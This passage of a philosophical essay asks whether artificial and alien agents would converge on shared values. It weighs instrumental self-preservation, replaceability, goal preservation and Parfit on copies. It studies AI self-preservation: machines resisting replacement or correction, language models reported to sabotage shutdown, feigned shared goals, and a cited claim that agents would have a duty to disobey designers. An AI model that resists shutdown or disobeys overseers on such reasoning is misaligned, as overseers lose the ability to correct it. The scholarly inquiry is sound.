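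In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) expects that advanced artificial agents would voluntarily adopt objective values if moral realism is true. She compares moral truths to theorems, which are the same whether a human, an alien or a machine proves them. She argues that such agents would share human values if those matched the objective ones, and that they would have a duty to disobey any designer's instructions that conflicted with the objective values.

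Her argument assumes the first of Häggström's conditions and is cautious about the second. She says there is "a decent chance" that humans and machines would agree, because it is still an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them. She rejects the third condition. Recognising an obligation, she says, is different from being made to fulfil it, and a free agent must be able to do wrong. This view of freedom is sensible, but it undermines her prediction. Free agents may have a duty to pursue the good and still pursue something else, and the fact that they choose freely gives no reason to expect them all to make the same choice.

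Sekatskaya has a better explanation of why an agent might *keep* good values. You would refuse a "Psychopathy Pill" that stopped you from caring about babies, even for a large reward, because you care about babies now. A machine that wholeheartedly identified with humane values might refuse to delete them for the same reason. But the sand-counter could also refuse a pill that made it care about pain, because it would then spend less time counting.

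### Wanting the good, whatever it is

Some agents would take the second pill. Philosophers distinguish between wanting the good *de re* ("of the thing") and wanting it *de dicto* ("of what is said"). In Forethought's example, Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing to do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she wants the good only *de re*. If she would switch, she wants it at least partly *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever turns out to be best.

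Michael Smith thought that caring about the good only de dicto was a kind of fetish, because good people care directly about their friends and about justice. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied that people can care in both ways. Someone might first help a stranger out of a desire to be moral, then come to care about the stranger directly.

An agent that wants the good de dicto, meaning that it wants to do whatever is good, will act on its moral beliefs even if internalism is false. If the sand-counter had been counting sand only because it thought this was the best thing to do, it would stop once it learned that something else was better. Even an externalist can therefore accept that agents who wanted above all to do what is best would pursue the same things once they agreed about what that was. But intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent has this desire, and Forethought doubts that many people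 have much of it. For example, if you suspected that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

### A dilemma for convergence

Forethought turns these doubts into a dilemma about whether most people would come to understand what is good and be moved to pursue it.

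If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, since there is something for them to discover. But nothing ties the moral truth to what they already want, so it will probably strike them as strange, or even alien. If externalism is true, they may accept it and not care. If internalism is true, believing it would motivate them, and people who foresee this may prefer not to find out, much as someone might avoid a lecture on how much to give to charity.

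If moral realism is false and what is good depends on each person's own preferences, the gap between morality and motivation is much smaller, but people are less likely to agree. On the simplest version of this view, what is good is whatever you now prefer, and other people prefer other things. A more sophisticated version appeals to what you would prefer after ideal reflection. But people can reflect in different ways, and if no way is objectively correct, each person has to choose how much weight to give their first intuitions, how much to give simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

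The conclusions also leave many details open, which Forethought calls "free parameters". Even two people who decide that only pleasure and pain matter may disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they agreed on all of these questions. Their present agreement is weak evidence that they would. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

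The dilemma is convincing for people as they are, but it has gaps when applied to ideal agents. Ideal agents already have full information, so they can't avoid the moral truth by refusing to look. The realist side then depends on externalism, or on weak internalism combined with strong competing desires. The other side depends on the assumption that if moral realism is false, no way of reflecting is objectively correct. Philosophers who think that rationality supplies desires would deny this, although the few desires Smith derives from agency would leave most of the free parameters open.

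How closely two agents must agree also depends on their task. If the alien and the machine both wanted less pain, either could look after a patient for one night in the other's place. But if the survivor will direct the settlement of planets for thousands of years, a small disagreement about which experiences matter could change nearly everything.

Forethought thinks convergence among hardly any minds, or among minds of many kinds, is more likely than the outcome many people expect, in which humans converge with one another but not with aliens or machines. Its reason is that shared human preferences are too vague to settle all the free parameters, so something else would have to make humans converge, and it might make aliens and machines converge as well. One candidate is experience itself, if having a good experience inclines someone to believe that it is good. The alien, which has felt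 pain, might learn from experience in this way, but the sand-counter could do so only if its engineers had built it to feel something.

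## Objective values that give each agent different aims

Suppose the engineers did build the sand-counter to feel pain. Suppose also that it and the alien know everything about value and always act on what they know. Existence, Knowledge and Motivation are then all true of them. They could still fight each other if they had learned that every agent ought to look after itself.

### Common aims and different aims

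In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory of morality or rationality agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. For example, a theory might give everyone the single aim that there be as little lying as possible. Anna ought then to lie if doing so would prevent five other people from lying. A theory that forbids each person to lie instead gives Anna the aim that Anna doesn't lie and Ben the aim that Ben doesn't, so Anna shouldn't lie even to prevent the other five lies.

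People with different aims can appear to share one. Every moral theory gives people the aim of acting morally, and every theory of rationality gives them the aim of acting rationally. Parfit calls these formal aims. Two agents can share a formal aim and still want incompatible outcomes. People who do have a common aim may need to do different things. If two people want to save a drowning child and only one can swim, only the swimmer has a reason to jump in.

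Thomas Nagel devised a more exact test in 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains. It starts by writing the principle behind a reason as a rule for every person *p*:

- If an act will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to promote it.
- If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to promote it.

The rule about making someone happy is agent-neutral because its "if" clause does not mention *p*, while the rule about friends is agent-relative because its "if" clause does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the test applies to a theory's basic principles, not to its account of what gives those principles their status. An agent-relative principle can therefore be just as objective as an agent-neutral one.

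### One dose of painkiller

Two patients, A and B, are in pain, and there is one dose of painkiller. A's pain is 4 and B's is 6, and the dose would completely relieve whoever took it.

| Who gets the dose | A's pain afterwards | B's pain afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If pain is bad agent-neutrally and nothing else is at stake, both patients should want the least total pain, so both should want B to have the dose. Nagel (1979) similarly says in *The Limits of Objectivity* that if you and a stranger are both injured and the stranger's pain is much worse, you should give the stranger the only dose.

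Now suppose that ethical egoism is the objective truth. Ethical egoism holds that an act is morally right if and only if it maximises the agent's self-interest (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). A should then try to minimise A's pain and B should try to minimise B's, so each wants the dose.

The two patients don't disagree about anything. Both accept egoism and know how much pain each of them is in, and A agrees that B ought to try to get the dose. But as Nagel points out, someone who accepts that other people have agent-relative reasons need not want them to act on those reasons. A can hide the bottle from B while thinking that B would be right to grab it.

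Egoism is an objective theory, although it may sound like the opposite, because if it is true, it is true whatever A wants. Under egoism, A acts wrongly by kindly handing over the dose at a real cost to A's own interests, even if A and everyone else approve. The same rule applies to both A and B.

Following that rule can leave both of them worse off. Suppose instead that each patient's pain is 10, and that each has a drug that works better on the other's injury. Each drug would take 2 off its owner's pain or 5 off the other patient's, and neither patient's choice affects the other's. Whatever B does, A will be in less pain if A keeps the drug, and the same goes for B. So two egoists both keep their drugs and get 2 units of relief each, when they would have got 5 if each had given the drug to the other. Parfit calls a theory with this result directly collectively self-defeating, and shows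 that an agent-neutral theory cannot be. If people's acts together produce the outcome that the theory ranks best, none of them could have improved on it by acting differently, so all of them have followed the theory.

This doesn't refute egoism. The patients might escape the problem by making a binding promise to exchange drugs, but that would coordinate only their actions, and each would still want relief for itself.

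### Nagel on pain and piano practice

Nagel thinks that pain is bad from an impersonal point of view. He considers three possibilities: pain is not bad at all, bad only for whoever has it, or simply bad. He concentrates on the last two because he finds it very hard to believe that someone has no reason to keep a hand off a hot stove.

Nagel says that if pain is bad only for whoever has it, then someone with a headache must believe that he has a reason to take an aspirin but that there is no reason for him to have one. An egoist can accept this peculiar-sounding conclusion, because "there is no reason for him to have one" may mean only that nobody else has a reason to want him to have one, which egoists already believe.

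Nagel has a better argument, about where the reason comes from. A person with a burn wants the pain to stop because of how it feels, not because of any plan or personal ideal, and he doesn't have to decide to want this. If the awfulness of the feeling is the whole reason, then the reason doesn't depend on whose pain it is, and it applies equally to anyone else's burn. An egoist has to say that the reason also depends on the pain being his own. But Parfit observes that a pain is no less painful because it is someone else's.

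Nagel admits that egoists do not contradict themselves, and that he is at a disadvantage in arguing for something he finds self-evident. He thinks egoists have the burden of proof, because once we consider the possibility that pain is simply bad, we need some reason to reject it. This seems right about pain, although an egoist who finds egoism equally self-evident will not be persuaded.

Nagel applies the argument to only some of the things people want. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a strong reason to practise, but other people have very little reason to care whether that person succeeds. They have some reason to care about the pain of disappointment and about people's freedom to pursue their ambitions. But the value of playing all the Beethoven sonatas by heart depends on having chosen that ambition. Roughly, Nagel thinks that desires we can't help having give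 everyone reasons, while desires we adopt give reasons mainly to ourselves.

Nagel also discusses duties not to mistreat people. In his example, your friends are badly hurt in a car accident on a lonely road, and the only car nearby belongs to a woman who has locked herself in her bathroom. You could make her tell you where the keys are by twisting her small grandchild's arm. The child's pain would be a much smaller evil than leaving your friends without help, but most people feel a powerful reason not to cause it. That reason is agent-relative, because it counts against your twisting the arm more than it counts in favour of stopping someone else from twisting it. Nagel is not sure that such reasons exist, but he thinks he can explain their force. If you twist the child's arm, you are aiming at his pain, so the pain that gives you a reason to stop is also your reason to continue.

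We can also look at such a choice from outside, as if selecting one possible world from a list. Nagel says that from this point of view "all choosers can agree about what should happen", which is the agreement Common aims requires. But he thinks each of us is also a particular person who has to act, and that the conflict between the two points of view has no natural resolution.

If Nagel is right, perfectly informed and well-motivated agents would share some aims but not all. Two aspiring pianists with only one piano would both want less pain in the world, but each would want the piano for themselves. They would be like Howard's two parents, who could agree that both their aims were worthwhile and still compete for the same life preserver.

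### Values that arise between people

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, rejects the choice between values that belong to one person and values that are simply there for everyone. She distinguishes two ways everyone might have a reason to care about something. According to what she calls Objective Realism, its value would exist even if there were no creatures to recognize it. She defends Intersubjectivism, the view that values arise from relations between people. Such values are real and can be shared, but they would not exist without rational agents.

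Korsgaard thinks Nagel misdescribes ambition. Someone who wants to write a widely read book on Kant's ethics usually thinks somebody should write a good book on the subject, and she wants to be that somebody. She doesn't usually think the book would be worth writing only because she wants to write it. Other people can share her belief that the book should be written, but the desire to be its author is her own. That desire may get her through years of hard work, though Korsgaard denies that it gives her any reason to stop a rival from writing the book. Wanting to stop the rival would be a perversion of ambition, just as wanting to prevent anyone else from making your beloved happy is a perversion of love.

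Korsgaard also thinks Nagel is wrong to say that the reason against twisting the child's arm is agent-relative. If Nagel's climber has a purely personal reason to climb Kilimanjaro and stays at home, nobody else has grounds to complain. But the child does have grounds to complain if you twist their arm, so your reason not to do it isn't purely personal. Korsgaard concludes that the reason belongs to both of you and comes from what people can demand of one another.

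This is a strong objection to treating moral duties like private projects, but it is less clear that shared reasons of this kind would give agents the same goals. Korsgaard says we should help other people with their ends out of respect for the people, not because we see the value of the ends. If her view covers the alien and the sand-counter, the alien may have a reason to help when the sand-counter urgently needs it. The alien would help for the sand-counter's sake, and need not care how many grains there are.

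She also refuses to add up benefits to different people. My happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but she thinks the sum is not good for anyone. So on her view, A should not give up the painkiller just because the total pain would then be 4 rather than 6. Instead, each should treat the other's pain as a reason because the other is a person with a claim on them. They might then agree that B needs the dose more, but they would have reached that agreement by considering what they owe each other, without first discovering a value that existed before they did. Korsgaard's account lets agents share reasons, but it gives up the kind of objective value that the argument for shared goals started from.

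### From "objective" to "agent-neutral"

"Pain is objectively bad" can mean two things:

- Everyone has a reason to reduce their own pain.
- Everyone has a reason to reduce anyone's pain.

A realist might claim that each agent has a reason to prevent their own pain, or that each agent has a reason to prevent anyone's pain. Either claim could be true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The first does not imply the second, so a realist needs a further argument to get from one to the other.

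Even if values don't depend on anyone's point of view, as moral realism holds, they may not matter equally from every point of view. A fact can be objective and still concern a relation to someone in particular. Penicillin can cure one patient and kill another who is allergic to it, regardless of anyone's opinion. A realist can likewise hold that relief is good for A when A has it, and that this gives only A a reason to pursue it. Values would matter equally from every point of view if they were like Korsgaard's sunlight, but moral realism does not require them to be.

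Nagel, himself a realist, says that assuming all real values must be agent-neutral is a form of "over-objectification". He says we can't assume this, just as we can't assume that everything real is physical.

Nagel had once tried to supply the missing argument. As Korsgaard reports it, he asked people to imagine that a stranger was tormenting them. They would resent this as well as dislike it, and their resentment would include the thought that the stranger had a reason to stop. To the stranger, they are just some person or other, so they must think that a person's suffering gives other people reasons simply because it is a person's suffering. They must then accept that other people's suffering gives them reasons too. Nagel later decided that this was not true of every kind of reason. Even in the case of torment, a consistent egoist can avoid the conclusion by fighting off the stranger without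 resentment and without thinking that the stranger has any reason to stop.

Parfit has a different argument against egoism. Under what he calls the Self-interest Theory of rationality, A should care equally about every part of A's own life. The best reason for A to care as much about a pain next year as about a pain today is that it will hurt just as much, but this is also true of B's pain. The egoist can reply that next year's pain will still be A's, while B's pain won't. Parfit answers that this shows only that time and personal identity are different, not that personal identity matters and time doesn't.

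A could avoid this difficulty by giving no special weight to A or to the present, which leads to common aims. But A could also avoid it by giving special weight to both. What A has most reason to do would then depend on what A cares about now, and A's aims might differ even from those of A's later self. Parfit defends a version of this view against egoism. His objection therefore makes egoism less attractive without making different agents more likely to have the same aims.

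The argument for shared goals works only if all the values that guide agents are agent-neutral, or at least if the agent-neutral ones settle every important choice. That is close to consequentialism, the view that the one ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. Consequentialists have arguments for their view, but a moral realist can reject all of them.

### Two programs with the same code

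Even agents with exactly the same design can have different aims if their goals refer to the agent that holds them. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines two copies of a program in the same environment. The program's goal is to gain resources. Each copy tries to gain them for itself, so the copies push the world towards different states.

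Skalse describes this using utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and an agent optimises the function if it pushes the world towards states with higher numbers. Suppose the first copy has 7 of 10 units of resources and the second has the other 3. The first copy's function assigns this state a 7, and the second copy's assigns it a 3. Moving one unit from the first copy to the second would lower the first number and raise the second.

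Robert Miles explains in a comment that the code contains something like the word "me". The goal "maximise the resources I control" does not assign a number to any state of the world until we know which copy is running it. Another commenter compares the copies to two clones, Alice and Bob, who fight over money because she wants dollars in her wallet and he wants them in his. Philosophers would call this an indexical preference, one that can only be stated with a word like "I", "here" or "now". Two copies of a paperclip machine would not have this problem if each just wanted more paperclips to exist, because the number of paperclips in the world is the same whichever copy counts them.

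One commenter thinks very smart copies would not stay in conflict. Before observing anything, each would rewrite its goal to give weight to every copy's resources, because it would not yet know which copy it was. Skalse replies that any agents with different preferences may have a reason to agree on a shared goal, if fighting would leave them worse off. Another commenter adds that a copy might not know the other existed, or might have to observe its surroundings before it could change its own code.

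## What reason for self-preservation remains when goals are shared

Suppose that after their long reflection, the alien and the sand-counter both want there to be less pain, whoever feels it, and want nothing else. They also agree about what pain is and how to compare one pain with another. The outpost still has enough power for only one of them. According to the replaceability premise, neither now has a reason to prefer being the survivor.

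### Why an agent with a goal protects itself

An agent can have a reason to avoid death without fearing it. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that advanced AI systems will try to protect themselves from harm unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" for such tendencies, because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so keeps people out of trouble, which helps them with most of their other goals. Survival can matter to the sand-counter in the same unemotional way, since it can't count anything once it is dead. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) gives a similar explanation for why some language models have sabotaged their own shutdown in tests.

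Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how general this reason is. Tarsney considers every lottery an agent could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. Suppose one option leaves the agent with all the lotteries that another would, plus more. If we pick the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, the agent is more likely than not to choose the option with more lotteries. A dead agent has only one lottery, whatever happens without it. If a living agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, then staying alive keeps that lottery available and may add others.

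In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) doubts that this amounts to a general tendency to survive. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we also pick at random. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. In a series of choices, she tends to prefer acts that could leave her with more choices later, but this can put her life at risk. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the plans she could make begin with playing, so, other things equal, she will probably play.

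The two results differ partly because Tarsney assumes that an agent can get the same outcome by standing idle as by dying, while Gallow allows Sia to care about the difference. A randomly chosen Sia might therefore want to be dead. Tarsney's assumption seems reasonable for the sand-counter, which cares only about the count, but Tarsney admits that real choices rarely add options without taking any away.

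An agent that would benefit from surviving won't necessarily do whatever it takes to survive. In the earlier draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many goals but isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that most of us could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we also value other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that two accounts of what it means to promote a goal both undermine the frightening conclusions people have drawn from instrumental convergence.

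### What would happen otherwise

An agent's instrumental reason to survive depends on what would happen if it died. In Tarsney's model, the lottery after an agent's death has no particular connection with the agent's goals. But if the alien shares the machine's goals, it will choose the lottery the machine would have wanted. If the machine survived instead, the alien would be dead, and the machine would have to do the work itself to get the same result. If it did the work exactly as well as the alien, it would gain nothing by surviving.

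A stylised case with invented numbers shows how the reason to survive shrinks. Suppose the machine would produce 100 units of relief from pain if it survived. If it dies, a replacement takes over. With probability *p*, the replacement shares the machine's goal and produces 100 × *c*, where *c* is its competence relative to the machine's. Otherwise it has other goals and produces only 10 units, more or less by accident. The expected loss from replacing the machine is then

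100 − [100*pc* + 10(1 − *p*)]

| Probability of a shared goal (*p*) | Relative competence (*c*) | Expected relief from the replacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 91 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 120 | −20 |

When the replacement is certain to share the machine's goal and is 20% more competent, the loss is −20, which is a gain, so the machine has a reason to step aside. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme version, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can control the universe.

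Greater competence can also make up for some doubt about the replacement's goals. For the loss to be zero, the replacement has to be 10% more competent than the machine if *p* is 0.9, and 90% more competent if *p* is 0.5.

The formula supports the replaceability premise when the other agent is certain to share the goal and is equally competent. But a little doubt restores a reason to survive, because an expected loss of 9% is very large when so much depends on the survivor.

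### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the replacement takes over the machine's work, but often the other agent would have been working anyway. Suppose the alien and the machine could relieve 160 units of pain together, and either could relieve 100 alone. If either died, 60 fewer units would be relieved, even though they share all their goals and are equally competent. The machine therefore has a strong reason to find more power and keep them both running, but it has the same reason to save the alien as to save itself.

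The formula also ignores how long convergence takes. Suppose the survivor will be in charge for 5,000 years, and the alien will pursue its old goals for the first 1,000 before adopting the machine's. If it works at a steady rate, it will produce a fifth of 10 units in the first period and four fifths of 100 units in the second, or 82 units in total. The machine would then lose 18 units by dying, even though the alien would eventually share its goals exactly. The loss could be much larger if the early decisions were hard to reverse.

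Another agent might also merely appear to share the machine's goals. An agent that wanted to be the one that survives for selfish reasons would benefit from claiming to care only about pain. Bostrom warns that an agent may cooperate as long as this serves its own goals, then suddenly stop when the situation changes.

Doubts like this can make two agents fight even if their goals are the same. Suppose the machine and the alien are each 99% sure that they have the right goal themselves, but only 90% sure that the other does. By the same arithmetic, each expects 99.1 units if it survives and 91 if the other does, so each tries to take the power. They might avoid the fight if the machine could let the alien inspect its code. If the inspection made the alien 99% sure about the machine too, the alien would no longer mind which of them survived, and could let the machine have the power.

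### Whether other agents would find the good anyway

If there are objective values, a replacement that starts with other goals may do better than 10. Williams (2013) argues in *Promoting Value As Such* that valuable outcomes are more likely to happen because they are valuable. All else equal, at least some other agents will probably recognise their value, pursue them for that reason and succeed. Williams thinks we can predict this without deciding which outcomes are most valuable. We therefore have a reason to help other people and our future selves recognise what is valuable, be motivated to pursue it and succeed.

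Suppose this raises the relief expected of a replacement with other goals from 10 to 40, because the replacement or its successors might come to see that pain is bad. If *p* is 0.5 and the replacement is as competent as the machine, the loss falls from 45 to 30. So an agent that believes others tend to discover the good has less to lose by dying.

Williams's argument also suggests that a dying agent should spend its last hours persuading its replacement to share its goal. On the original figures, if the machine could raise the probability of a shared goal from 0.5 to 0.9 by explaining why pain matters, it would save 36 units.

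This argument doesn't require all rational agents to converge, only that agents recognise value often enough to make a difference and that those who are mistaken about it do less harm than the others do good. Someone might doubt even that, because the sibling-killers also pursue what they believe to be valuable, and helping them succeed would mean more dead siblings. The words "all else equal" allow for cases like this, but they make it hard to say how much reassurance an agent that knows little about its replacement should take from Williams's argument.

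### Protecting goals or correcting them

An agent's future self is also a kind of replacement, because it may have different goals. An agent usually has a reason to keep its present goals, since it judges any new goal by the old ones. For software that can switch bodies or duplicate itself, Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive. He suggests that we might track such agents by their final values, as "teleological threads", rather than by their bodies or memories.

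Gallow finds keeping one's current desires more plausible than anything else on Bostrom's list of goals that most agents would share. Suppose an agent, Sia, will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and she can change her desires now so that she will choose *a*. The change makes no difference to what she gets if she already prefers *a*, but if she prefers *b*, she loses the prize she wants. So if she cares only about the prize, keeping her desires is never worse and sometimes better.

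*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational. In a simplified version of one of its examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will stop wanting to paint it unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and never finishes the wall. She worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so she seems never to have failed to pursue the goal while she had it.

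A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies that Marian was irrational to decide not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be. This seems right if her goal was a blue wall. She would have had no reason to press the button if she had only wanted never to fail at a goal she still had, but most goals aren't like that.

A belief in objective values can give an agent another reason to protect its goals. As Southan says in the same discussion, an agent that believes an act is wrong may have a reason to avoid goal changes that would later lead it to do that act. But the belief can also make an agent want to change its goals. An agent that wants the good de dicto, meaning whatever turns out to be good, should welcome a good argument that its present aims are mistaken.

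Suppose such an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its present aims are correct. A period of reflection would correct mistaken aims 80% of the time but corrupt correct ones 10% of the time. Afterwards its aims would have an 87% chance of being correct (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8), so it should reflect. If it had started out 95% sure, reflection would lower that chance to 89.5%, so it should refuse. A sibling-killer who is certain of her duty would therefore refuse this kind of reflection, however much she wanted to do what is objectively best.

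An agent that doubts its own aims also has less reason to survive. If it has a 70% chance of having the right aims, its survival is worth 73 units on the original figures, not 100. An equally competent replacement with a 90% chance of having the right aims would be worth 91, so the agent should let it take over, even if the two disagree about what is valuable. An agent that cared about its present aims for their own sake would instead have Bostrom's reason to protect them, and so to resist being replaced.

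### Lives and things worth keeping

So far, an agent's survival has mattered only for the work it would do. But its life may also be valuable in itself. The alien might enjoy its life, and its death might be bad even if someone else could do all its work. If this value is objective and agent-neutral, it gives both the alien and the machine a reason to want the alien to survive, apart from its usefulness. If they would do the same work but the alien's life would go much better than the machine's, both should want the alien to have the power. An agent-relative reason, such as a special duty to look after oneself, could still make each prefer itself, but they no longer have such aims.

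Suppose instead that engineers offer to dismantle the machine and use its parts to build another that would be 5% more competent and have an equally good life. The exchange would increase the total benefit, but something also seems wrong with destroying a valuable being just to get a slightly better one.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we have a reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable in itself, even if we could replace it with something equally good or better. On his view, if you destroy a fine statue to make a slightly finer one, you treat the old statue as a mere container of beauty. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about how much value they contain, but doubts that this is enough to justify Cohen's view. Suppose you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses but gain another of hers that is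 just as valuable. You could accept the exchange without seeing the first dress as a mere container of value. Cohen's view also seems to imply that we have a reason to keep a pleasant sensation when we could have a more pleasant one instead.

Samuel Scheffler's version covers only valuable things that we value. Valuing something involves being attached to it, and he thinks we can't be attached to something that doesn't exist yet. This explains why we might prefer an old statue to a planned one. But Nebel objects that we also have a reason to preserve things nobody is attached to, such as wilderness on a planet nobody has visited.

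Nebel's own proposal starts from things that are worth caring about for their own sakes, which certainly include people. We have a reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, its preservation is good for it. If the machine is worth caring about for its own sake, dismantling it early would be bad for it. Not building the new machine wouldn't be bad for anyone, because, on a view many philosophers hold, it can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. So the benefits of the new machine's life don't give us a reason to build it for its own sake that could cancel our reason to keep the old one. A pleasant sensation is different because we care about it for the sake of the person who feels it, and that person can have a better one instead.

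If either Cohen or Nebel is right, the formula leaves out a reason for the machine to refuse the engineers' offer. But other reasons can outweigh it. If the new machine would relieve twice as much pain, the old one might still have to agree to the exchange.

But the alien already exists, so neither view gives the machine a reason to prefer itself to the alien. It would be good for each of them to survive. On Nebel's view, both have a reason to preserve the machine for its sake and the alien for the alien's sake. If the machine says that it is a valuable being and nobody should treat it as replaceable, the alien can say the same.

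Scheffler's version comes closer to supporting a preference for oneself, because the machine might be attached to its own life and hardly know the alien. But if it had spent centuries with the alien, it might be just as attached to the alien's life. And if the machine does care more about its own life, it has a goal besides reducing pain, so it and the alien no longer share all their goals.

Nebel's view could favour the alien or the machine if only one of them was worth caring about for its own sake. He leaves open whether only people and other sentient beings are worth caring about in this way. If so, and if the machine felt nothing, there would be a reason to preserve the alien for its own sake but not the machine, so the machine would have a reason to give the alien the power.

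## Being copied: what matters in survival and what copies would choose

The alien and the machine at the outpost might differ in competence, in how well their lives would go, or in whether they could feel anything, and any of these differences could be a reason to save one rather than the other. Two exact copies of the machine would not differ in any of these ways. If the engineers loaded its program and memories into identical hardware, both machines would remember counting the same grains of sand, and both would want to count more.

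### Three kinds of indistinguishability

Someone who calls two copies indistinguishable may mean any of three things:

- An observer finds them exactly alike.
- Neither can tell from the inside which one it is.
- Either will do for a given purpose.

Two copies can be indistinguishable in one of these senses but not in another. If the engineers paint a "2" on the copy's back, an observer can tell the machines apart, but neither machine can see its own back, so neither knows which one it is. If the engineers instead leave the outsides alone and tell each machine its number, each machine knows which one it is, but the observer can't tell them apart. The alien and the sand-counter might be equally good at relieving pain, though they are easy to tell apart. Even exact likeness doesn't always make things interchangeable. Parfit mentions the wish to keep one's own wedding ring, which an exact replica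 would not satisfy.

Exact copies are qualitatively but not numerically identical. If someone paints a white billiard ball red, it is still numerically the same ball but no longer qualitatively the same. The phrase "the same person" can mean either kind of identity. When people say that a man is not the same person since his accident, they mean that his character has changed, not that someone else has replaced him.

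A mind can be exactly like any number of other minds, but it can't be numerically identical to two different ones. If the original were the same individual as both of its copies, the two copies would be a single individual.

### One person with two successors

Parfit uses this fact to argue that numerical identity is not what we should care about when we care about our own future. His argument goes roughly as follows.

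1. You would survive if surgeons moved your whole brain into a new body.
2. People have survived the destruction of half their brain. So you would also survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other.
3. Now suppose that they transplant both halves, into the bodies of your two identical siblings. Each of the people who wake up seems to remember your life and has your character and intentions.
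4. These are two different people. They could live at opposite ends of the Earth, and after many years they might play tennis together without recognising each other. So you can't be both of them.
5. Each has exactly as good a claim to be you as the other. So you are not just one of them, and the best description is that you are neither.
6. But your relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other half of your brain had been destroyed, and in that case you would have survived. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
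7. So division is not nearly as bad as death, although nobody afterwards is you. Identity is therefore not what matters.

The operation may never be possible, because surgeons may never be able to split the lower brain. But surgeons have disconnected the two hemispheres of real patients' brains, and Parfit takes the results to show that one person's consciousness can divide into two streams.

The fifth step would fail if each person had an indivisible soul, since the soul might go with one half of the brain, and whoever received that half would be you. Parfit answers that split-brain patients are evidence against such a soul. Even if it existed, neither of the people who woke up could know whether they had it, because both would be equally convinced that they did.

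Parfit holds that what matters in survival is a relation he calls R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity, or both. Two people at different times are connected if, for example, one remembers what the other experienced or carries out what the other intended. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so you can be continuous with a child whose days you have mostly forgotten. On Parfit's view, personal identity is just R plus uniqueness, where uniqueness means that only one future person is related to you by R. Uniqueness therefore depends on whether anyone else is also related to you by R, and Parfit doesn't see how that could make much difference to the value of your relation to the first person.

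He allows that it could make a small difference. Someone who wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher might welcome division, because each successor could take one career and be glad of the other's success. But if you most want to write a certain book, both successors will want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. And if you are torn between an unpleasant duty and a tempting alternative, you can't solve the problem by assigning the duty to one successor, because that successor will be just as torn and will ask why the other shouldn't do it.

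### The Branch-Line Case

Division ends the original and leaves two successors, whereas copying usually leaves the original in place. In a story by Parfit, a Scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds a Replica from the record. The traveller makes this trip often, but one day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the New Scanner doesn't destroy the body, but that it has damaged his heart and he will die within a few days. The traveller then talks by video link to his Replica, who promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book.

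The traveller finds this only a little consoling, because when he pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing. But Parfit argues that the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, and he compares them to the effects of a sleeping pill he had taken. The pill lets you stay awake for an hour but erases your memory of the second half. If you solve a practical problem then, you have to write yourself a letter, since you won't remember the solution the next day. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor. The dying traveller is in a similar position, because the Replica carries on from the moment he pressed the button and won't remember his last few days.

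In the case of the pill, nobody else is awake during the half-hour. To address this difference, Parfit imagines someone who can divide his mind for ten minutes and work on an exam question in two streams of thought, neither aware of the other. If one person can have two streams at once, he says, the traveller can regard the Replica's stream as his own. Parfit admits that this is one of the cases in which his view is hardest to believe. He also limits the claim to brief overlaps. If the Replica had been living its own life for forty years, the traveller's death would be much more like an ordinary death.

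If Parfit is right, a machine loses very little when engineers switch it off the same day they copied it. It loses much more if they made the copy forty years earlier, even if the copy still has the same goals and would do the same work.

### Holding on to identity, or to the brain

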